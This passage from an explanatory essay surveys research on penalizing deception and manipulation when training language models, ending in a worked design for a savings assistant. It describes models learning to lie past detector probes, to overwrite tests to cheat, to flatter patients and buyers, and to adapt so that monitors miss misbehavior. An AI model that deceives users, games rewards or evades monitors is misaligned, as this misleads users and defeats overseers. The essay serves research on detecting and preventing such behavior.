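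If the probe caught lies at random with probability q, the average lie would be worth 2 − 3q points, and lying would score no better than honesty once the probe caught a third of all lies. But the assistant lied in 93% of its replies when the probe caught 57% of lies, and in 8% when it caught 95%. The change came at a detection rate of around 70 to 75%.

The result probably differed from the arithmetic because the probe missed some kinds of lie more often than others, and a model that tries many replies can learn which kinds still earn reward. At high detection rates, the reward model was trained on too few undetected lies to learn that evaluators liked them.

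Two other training choices made a large difference to how often the assistant lied. One was Direct Preference Optimization, which trains on a fixed set of replies instead of having the model generate new ones. With this method, the assistant lied less than 25% of the time at realistic detection rates. The other was a stronger penalty for drifting away from an honest starting model. At a detection rate of about 70%, a strong penalty brought lying close to zero, while a weak one left about 90% of replies as undetected lies. Both choices limit exploration, but they also limit what else the model can learn.

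Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues applied the method to much larger models in *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026). With a probe that caught 99% of lies, undetected deception fell from 34% of replies for a model with 1 billion parameters to 14% for one with 405 billion. The largest model had only one run, but the trend at high detection rates held without it. This is good evidence against the idea that more capable models necessarily get better at beating a detector.

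They also tried a version without a careful evaluator, in which every flagged reply got −1, even if it was true. This is nearly a plain penalty on detection, and it worked about as well, leaving roughly 10–20% undetected deception when the probe caught at least 90% of lies.

False alarms were the main practical problem. For some models, a probe trained on a different dataset wrongly flagged more than 30% of truthful replies when its threshold was set to catch 90% of lies. The cheaper version still worked even when the false alarm rate reached about 50%. But every comparison in the training data paired a truthful reply with a deceptive one, so the study hardly tests the danger in the worked case, that false alarms earn a bland reply more reward than an honest one.

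### Random errors and patterned ones

Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, separated a detector's accuracy from the pattern in its mistakes. They trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, on programming problems where it could cheat by overwriting the tests. When they applied a simple penalty based on a probe or a judge model, most runs still ended in cheating, and the detectors became less accurate as the model adapted to them.

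The researchers then built artificial detectors with 70% or 90% accuracy by randomly flipping some of the correct labels. These worked at least as well as real detectors that had been equally or more accurate before training, because the model could learn nothing from random mistakes.

Their figures for the 90% detector are close to those in the worked case. Cheating earned 3.5 points, and a 3-point penalty applied nine times out of ten reduced this to an average of 0.8. An honest attempt succeeded about 35% of the time and earned 1.55 on average, or 1.25 after false alarms. The penalty therefore made honesty the higher-scoring choice, although cheating had earned more than twice as much without it.

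Testing a detector before training is therefore a poor way to predict how well it will work as a penalty. Four judge models scored about the same before training, but the more capable ones generally lost less accuracy during it. The judge that Akbulut and colleagues built to detect manipulative cues did far worse on borderline replies than on clear ones. Its mistakes are unlikely to be random, since a skillful omission is harder to detect than a threat.

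Light penalties didn't stop the cheating. Heavy ones suppressed it more often but made evasion more likely. With the heaviest penalty, which was proportional to the detector's score, the model almost stopped giving correct answers in 40% of runs. Discarding flagged replies instead of penalizing them kept the model's activations from shifting in ways that hid cheating from the probe, but it didn't stop the cheating that the probe had missed from the start. It had no benefit with judge models. Wong and colleagues also cite findings that penalizing misbehavior in a model's written reasoning can make the reasoning less revealing without ending the misbehavior.

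Their medical chat setting is closer to manipulation. Patients suggested a diagnosis, which was wrong half the time. The model earned 1 point for agreeing with a physician's answer and half a point for agreeing with a mistaken patient. Without a detector, it learned to go along with patients. A simple penalty based on a probe didn't help, but one based on a judge helped somewhat.

The researchers then made the detectors more sensitive and added easier problems. They also used a more capable judge in the judge runs and discarded flagged replies in the probe runs. Agreement with mistaken patients fell by about 22 points with the probe and 23 with the judge, to the level of a model trained without the faulty reward. Medical accuracy fell by about one point with the probe and did not fall with the judge.

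This is one of the most encouraging results for a developer who wants to penalize manipulation, but the setting favored honesty. The right diagnosis earned twice as much reward as flattery, so the model gained from honesty whenever it could work out the answer. Users who prefer flattery to good advice create the opposite incentive.

### Penalizing false beliefs directly

A detector is less uneven if it measures what the listener ends up believing instead of looking for particular tactics. Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL*, tested this with a model that tried to persuade a buyer to view a house. Another language model played the buyer, and a further one estimated what the buyer believed about features such as the house's size. Leaving out the averaging over the seller's messages, their measure is:

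M = |b₁ − φ| − |b₀ − φ|

Here φ (phi) stands for the true facts, b₀ for the buyer's beliefs before the conversation and b₁ for the beliefs afterward. The differences are added up over all the features. M is positive if the buyer ends up further from the truth. Lies and misleading hints count equally if they have the same effect, and a correct explanation lowers the score however much it changes the buyer's mind. Across four kinds of dialogue, this measure correlated at 0.79 with human ratings of deception, higher than any of the alternatives tested.

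After training, the score was 0.11, compared with 0.49 for the standard chat version of the same model, a reduction of 77.6%. The reward for the sales task was 0.40 instead of 0.53. Honesty may not have caused this difference, because a model trained with another algorithm to maximize the sales reward alone also got 0.40.

The headline figure comes from a run that used the belief measure as its reward, so it probably doesn't test a penalty competing with a strong incentive to deceive. A run with the other algorithm combined the two goals and scored 0.29 for false beliefs, about a third lower than the 0.44 for the model trained on sales alone.

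The measure also relies on a list of facts that the researchers wrote. A seller who misled the buyer about something not on the list, such as flooding in the neighborhood, would not have lost any reward.

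## What a workable measure would need

A list of facts leaves gaps, as the flooding example showed, but a developer can see exactly what the score covers, which is rarely true of the broader measures. A usable M has to be computable from the trainer's data, separate manipulation from counsel, stay stable across judges and settings, and keep working when a model is optimized against it. In light of the experiments, these four demands can be restated more concretely as six requirements.

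| Requirement | Reason for it | Attainable now? |
|---|---|---|
| A named part of the user's state to protect | Every useful reply changes the user somehow | Yes, but choosing it is a value judgment |
| A stated baseline | One reply can look good or bad depending on the comparison | Yes, where people agree on the relevant facts |
| A judge outside the model's influence | People often approve of what misled them | Partly |
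| Evidence on outcomes as well as wording | Manipulative cues say little about effects | For whole models, not for single replies |
| Known error rates on subtle cases | A judge can do well on clear cases and badly on borderline ones | Yes, with expert labeling |
| A new test after training | Detectors can get worse as the model adapts | Yes |

The fourth requirement is expensive but realistic, since Akbulut and colleagues measured beliefs and behavior in more than 10,000 people. No existing method meets all six requirements for conversation in general. Several designs meet some of them, and two of these try to do without a manipulation score.

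### Removing the incentive

A penalty discourages a model from influencing the user but leaves its incentive to do so in place. A developer could instead design training so that this influence adds nothing to the model's reward. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) shows how to do this with causal influence diagrams, which draw arrows from a system's decision to the things it affects and from those things to the reward.

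A diagram for the savings assistant could have four boxes: the reply, its quality, the user's enthusiasm for the fund, and the user's rating. Arrows lead from the reply to the rating both through quality and through enthusiasm, since people who are excited about an investment tend to rate the assistant highly. The model has an instrumental control incentive over the user's enthusiasm if it could change its reward by controlling that enthusiasm. A diagram allows such an incentive exactly when arrows lead from the decision (here, the reply) through that box to the reward (here, the rating).

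A path-specific objective counts only the reward that arrives by permitted routes. Let s(y) be the quality of reply y and z(y) the enthusiasm it produces. Ordinary training maximizes r(s(y), z(y)). The path-specific version maximizes:

R(y) = r(s(y), z(ȳ))

Here ȳ is a default reply, such as a neutral fact sheet, so z(ȳ) is the same whatever the model writes. Suppose the rating is the sum of quality and enthusiasm. A flattering reply scores 5 for quality and 4 for enthusiasm, while a plain one scores 7 for quality and 1 for enthusiasm. Ordinary training gives the flattering reply the higher score, 9 to 8. If the default reply produces an enthusiasm of 1, the path-specific scores are 5 + 1 = 6 for the flattering reply and 7 + 1 = 8 for the plain one.

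The resulting system does not try to hold the user's state constant. In one of Farquhar and colleagues' examples, an agent wants to reach an ice cream before it melts, and a person blocks the short path. An ordinary agent pushes the person into a river and gets a reward of 10. The path-specific agent calculates its reward as if the person were still on the path, so pushing gains it nothing, and it takes the long way for a reward of 1. If the person falls in for some other reason, the agent takes the short path. Likewise, an assistant trained this way could respond to a user's enthusiasm without a reason to create it.

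Carroll and colleagues describe this approach as hiding an incentive, since training ignores an influence that still exists. One advantage over the tests of intent is that the developer doesn't have to detect what the model is aiming at. But someone has to decide which part of the user's state to cut out of the reward. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt call a state "delicate" if a good reward for it is hard to specify and deliberate attempts to influence it can easily do harm. Their example is political beliefs. They concede that deciding what is delicate is a complicated ethical choice.

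If all of a user's beliefs counted as delicate, an AI math tutor would get no reward for teaching. In the savings case, a possible compromise is to treat the share the user decides to invest as delicate, but leave their knowledge of the fund's fees open to influence.

Removing an incentive also doesn't prevent side effects. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt tested their method on simulated recommender systems, with users' preferences as the delicate state. They tried three defaults: the preferences users would develop under random recommendations, a simple rule for how preferences normally change, and the users' starting preferences. All three slowed the drift in preferences without meaningfully reducing accuracy. But preferences drifted even under random recommendations, because the simulated users grew more interested in whatever they saw. The method makes a system safe only if the delicate state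 is also "stable", meaning that unintended influence is unlikely to do harm, and nobody has shown this for people who ask chatbots about money.

A newer method, *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025), uses the same kind of diagram for language models. Ordinary reinforcement learning adds up rewards over many steps, so an early step can be rewarded for setting up a later one. In a conversation, a model could win a user's trust in the first message and exploit it in the tenth. *MONA* trains each step only on its own reward plus an overseer's estimate of how useful the step will be later. The paper proves that a model trained this way has no incentive to control later states or rewards.

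In one experiment, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote test cases for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. Ordinary training taught it to write test cases that were correct but trivial to pass. When trained with the new method, it earned less of the measured reward but wrote code that did better on separate, high-quality tests.

This method could remove the reward for building up a user's dependence over fifty messages. Farquhar and colleagues say it would not help with a single flattering reply. It also leaves the model an incentive to manipulate the overseer who estimates later usefulness. The method gives up good strategies that the overseer doesn't understand, so Farquhar and colleagues did not recommend it for the systems of early 2025.

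### Indifference to what the user ends up wanting

A path-specific objective is one way to train indifference. Byrnes rejected this indifference because a good explainer has to care whether the listener understands. Byrnes would rather have an AI that acts like a disagreeable nerd who keeps trying to correct people.

One reader replied that this nerd is hard to tell from a sincere believer in a conspiracy theory. Both work hard to help the listener understand, and they differ only in whether they are right. Caring about understanding therefore isn't enough, and somebody also has to check whether what the listener is led to believe is true.

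The obvious compromise is a model with goals for what users understand but not for what they want. Byrnes doubts this would work, because beliefs and desires are so entangled. This is a serious problem for an AI that explains new ideas about its own safety, since nobody could write down the correct beliefs in advance. It is less serious for the savings assistant, because a developer can list the fund's fees, returns and losses beforehand, reward explanations that get these across, and leave the share the user then chooses out of the reward. The explanation will still affect the user's decision, but the model isn't rewarded for pushing it either way.

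This meets the first requirement by naming a part of the user's state, but it doesn't supply a judge. A model that is indifferent to that state can also still mislead people by accident or through learned behavior.

### Banning a few clear practices

Armstrong thought that a developer could at least rule out extreme manipulation by banning particular practices, which might be enough if the AI's abilities were limited in some way, but added that a ban might not help. Armstrong also tentatively suggested giving the AI values close to people's own, so that it would have less need to manipulate them.

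For a chatbot, the list might include threats, invented deadlines, claims to be human and pleas not to end the conversation. Judges can recognize most of these from the transcript, so their error rates should be low and easy to measure. People with very different politics could also agree on the list.

A ban on specific practices is worth having because threats and fake deadlines are bad in themselves. But it misses other manipulation, such as the steering without obvious cues in Akbulut and colleagues' experiments or the nudges against booking that survived a filter for lies. A low count of banned practices therefore isn't evidence that a model doesn't manipulate.

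### Penalizing falsehood and non-disclosure

Another option is to penalize something close to manipulation but easier to check. The most developed proposal, in *Truthful AI* (Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues, 2021), is a standard against "negligent falsehoods", meaning statements that are unacceptably likely to be false when an AI system should have been able to tell. The savings assistant would be negligent if it gave the fund's worst annual loss as 10% when its own documents say 18%, but not if it copied an error from a normally reliable source.

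A standard based on damage would require someone to trace a statement's effects far beyond the conversation, and would miss people who never realize they were deceived. A standard based on honesty would require a model to state only what it believes, which raises the problem of measuring its beliefs. It also creates a loophole, because if training rewards a false statement and punishes dishonesty, the model can satisfy both by coming to believe the falsehood.

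By design, the standard doesn't consider why a system made a statement or how the listener reacted, and it almost always lets the system stay silent. Evans and colleagues also want AI to avoid misleading people with true statements, but consider that goal too vague to enforce. Users could partly make up for this by questioning a truthful system about its earlier answers, for example by asking whether a trusted third party would call them misleading, but only if they think to ask.

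*JANUS* (Giannouris, Kabir and Ananiadou, 2026), a recent benchmark, measures what such a standard would miss. Twelve model setups, including GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek v4, received six facts about each of 160 decisions. Three facts favored a choice, such as buying an insurance plan, and three weighed against it. Each model summarized the facts once with neutral instructions and once in the role of someone whose institution wanted people to make that choice, but was never told to mislead.

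The models rarely left facts out. In the institutional role they still included 98.9% of the favorable facts and 98.5% of the unfavorable ones. What changed was the presentation:

- Favorable facts moved ahead of unfavorable ones. On a scale where 1 means that the favorable fact in a pair always comes first and 0 that it never does, the average shift was 0.11.
- The wording became more favorable for all 12 setups. On a scale from −1 to 1, the average shift was 0.20, equivalent to one neutral description in five becoming a favorable one.

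One summary described a family's maximum yearly cost of $8,900 as "just $8,900" and a refusal to cover most out-of-network care as an "emergency safety net". Slant was among the highest in finance and almost absent in law. Larger models and models that reasoned before answering were not consistently more neutral.

Most of these summaries would have passed a check for false statements or missing facts, but the slant still mattered to readers. Giannouris and colleagues showed two annotators the 25 most slanted and 25 least slanted pairs of summaries, along with all six facts for each pair. The annotators said that the institutional version gave a better impression than the facts warranted in 56% of their judgments on the most slanted pairs, compared with 14% on the least slanted.

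Disclosure has a similar appeal because a developer often knows whether a commercial tie exists. *Generative Engine Optimization Creates Underexamined Risks* (2026), a position paper about companies that shape web pages so that chatbots will cite them, proposes labeling answers that rely on sources with a commercial interest. The label would depend on signals that leave little room for interpretation, such as tracking codes in links or markup that identifies sponsored content. The paper warns that too many labels could harm legitimate sources, and it recommends that platforms measure false positives and explain that a commercial tie doesn't make an answer wrong.

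Such ties matter for financial advice. *AI Financial Advice* (2026) compared the prompts people wrote with the advice language models gave them. Fewer than 3% of people named an investment product by its ticker symbol, but the models sometimes recommended branded products. A disclosure rule would at least let users know whether someone had paid for the recommendation. It wouldn't cover the approval-seeking assistant, which seeks a high rating, not a commission.

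### Judgments from people who know more

Users often approve of advice because it misled them, so a developer could collect their ratings after they know how the advice turned out. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested a version of this that doesn't require waiting. After a simulated user takes a chatbot's advice, another model simulates the result, and the user rates the chatbot after seeing that result.

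The main setting was an online store where only the chatbot had access to each product's features. Chatbots trained on immediate ratings learned to claim that a television had 8K resolution when none of the available ones did. Customers were pleased until the television arrived without it. The model that simulates the result isn't given the conversation, so the chatbot can't improve its rating by inflating the customer's expectations.

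The researchers then had 200 people use chatbots trained in the two ways.

| Result | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on ratings after the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Rating right after the chat (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the truth (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Actual benefit (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Share who regretted the purchase | 64% | 23% |

Right after the chat, people couldn't tell the better adviser from the worse one. This strongly supports collecting ratings from people who know the facts, although the models were small and the researchers used only ten shopping scenarios.

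The method fits shopping better than savings. A television's resolution is a fixed fact, but a good investment can lose money and a terrible one can do well for years. If users rated the savings assistant after seeing the fund's return, they would be rating the market as much as the advice. The store experiment also gave no further information to people who bought nothing, so their later ratings couldn't show whether the chatbot had wrongly talked them out of a purchase. Liang and colleagues expect that long chains of consequences will need more elaborate simulations.

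Using real outcomes to set rewards conflicts with the MONA method, which forbids rewards based on what happened after the model acted, because the model could again earn reward by setting up later events. MONA does allow rewards based on an overseer's forecast. A developer who wants both protections could therefore show raters the relevant facts, or an independent forecast, instead of waiting for the real result.

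### A narrow design for the savings assistant

Parts of these proposals can be combined if the task is small enough. Suppose a developer wants an assistant that helps people divide their savings between a risky fund and an index fund.

The design protects a delicate state, which is the share that the user puts in the risky fund. No part of the reward may depend on whether that share goes up or down. The assistant may influence the user's knowledge of the two funds, because improving it is the assistant's job.

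**The baseline** is a user who has read only a neutral table. The table gives each fund's average return, worst one-year loss, annual fee and any period when the money can't be withdrawn. Financial experts choose the rows before training begins, without input from the model. Covering both funds also prevents the trick in the bandit example, where the informant showed real results from only one machine.

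Every reply must include this table. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) gives some reason to think the format helps. When users added a short request for a table, models that had been favoring sponsored products stopped doing so in all twelve cases tested, but the request offered no protection when the sponsored products were harmful.

**What the penalty covers.** M is a simple count:

M = false claims about either fund + missing table rows + undisclosed commercial ties

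A program can check the rows and compare any recommended product with a list of the developer's commercial partners. A judge model checks the claims in the text against the table and the funds' official documents. The table below shows how the count would treat some invented replies.

| What the reply does | M |
|---|---|
| Gives the risky fund's worst loss as 10%, when it was 18% | 1 |
| Leaves out the row on fees | 1 |
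| Recommends a partner's fund without mentioning the partnership | 1 |
| Describes a 1.45% annual fee as "just 1.45%" | 0 |
| Says "your children shouldn't have to support you" | 0 |
| Explains the table and asks when the user will need the money | 0 |

Because most of the count comes from exact checks, honest replies should rarely lose points by mistake. The developer can then set a large penalty weight without pushing the model toward replies that recommend nothing.

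M is zero for both the slanted fourth reply and the honest last one, so the task reward has to determine which of them training prefers, whatever the penalty weight. The developer recruits raters who, before seeing any reply, study the table and write down the share they would choose. The raters then compare pairs of replies and pick the more helpful one. This approximates the path-specific objective, since the raters form their view of the fund from the default text and not from the reply they are judging.

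A reward model trained on these choices would score the replies during training. Liang and colleagues used 11,000 simulated comparisons for each task. Lambert estimates that a human judgment costs a dollar or more, so collecting that many from people would cost at least $11,000 per task, and probably several times that because the raters have to study the table first.

Informed raters are less likely to form false impressions than ordinary users, but they will miss some misleading text. The annotators in the *JANUS* study knew all the facts and compared the two versions side by side, yet they called the institutional version misleading in only 56% of judgments on the most slanted pairs.

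A developer could add a judge for favorable wording. *JANUS* reports that in a check of 100 descriptions, its judge, a small Qwen model, caught 25 of the 28 that people considered slanted toward the institution's goal, but also flagged 6 of the 32 that people considered neutral. When the researchers reran part of the study with a Llama model as the judge, the measured slant in one model's replies rose from 0.19 to 0.29. A stronger judge might do better, but these errors are large enough that the developer should start by using the judge only for testing, not in the training penalty.

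To measure outcomes before release, the developer gives 250 randomly chosen people the table alone and another 250 a conversation with the assistant. If final shares vary about as much as assumed earlier, these groups are large enough to detect an average difference of five percentage points. Everyone also takes a short quiz on the two funds.

Suppose the people who talked with the assistant put eight percentage points more of their money into the risky fund. If they also did better on the quiz, the assistant may have cleared up a misunderstanding. If they did no better, something else in the conversation changed their choice, and the developer should read the transcripts. The developer should also break down the results by when people need the money, since an assistant that pushed retirees toward the fund and younger people away from it could show no average effect.

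**Testing again after training.** People check a fresh sample of the trained model's replies, mostly ones the judge passed. If they read 300 passed replies and find no false claims, probably fewer than 1% of all passed replies contain one. If they find several, the model may have learned which false claims the judge misses, and the developer has to improve the judge and train again.

A good deal of manipulation would still go unpenalized. The guilt-inducing remark about the user's children lowers the score only if the raters dislike it. There is also no penalty for leaving out facts that aren't in the table, such as an investigation into the fund's manager. The table contains nothing about the user's own life, so the assistant could skip asking whether they need the money next spring without being penalized. The outcome test looks at one conversation at a time, so it would miss a weekly nudge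 of half a percentage point. The approval-seeking assistant and the informing one still get the same score when they send the same reply. The design doesn't distinguish between them, but is meant to make approval harder to win without informing the user.

### Narrow measures or a general one

One argument for a general measure is that a narrow penalty makes the tactics it misses relatively more rewarding, and a capable model has many of those to choose from. *MONA* similarly criticizes "patching", in which developers notice a bad behavior and change the reward to discourage it, because this works only for behavior that the overseer can detect. The savings design also depends on a short list of agreed facts, which nobody can write for someone who asks whether to leave their partner. A general measure would apply to such conversations too, and relationships were among the topics where Sharma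 and colleagues most often found the potential for disempowerment.

The case for narrow measures is that people can find their errors. Anyone can check whether a reply gave the wrong fee, and users or regulators can dispute the list of facts. Evans and colleagues similarly defend their standard against falsehoods by arguing that when a standard is vague, developers don't know what it requires and outsiders can't easily tell when someone has broken it. With a general judge of manipulation, the same value judgments may be hidden in the training labels. If the judge wrongly flags 10% of honest replies, people may not notice until the model has become evasive.

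The narrow measure is currently the better choice for a training penalty, because training a model against a score teaches it to exploit the score's errors. A general judge is more useful for tests that don't feed into the reward, where its scores can be averaged over thousands of replies and the model hasn't learned to exploit the judge's errors. These tests become less reliable if the developer keeps retraining until the model passes, since that also selects for models that the judge misjudges. The developer would need to hold back some tests until the end and replace them once they had influenced a decision.
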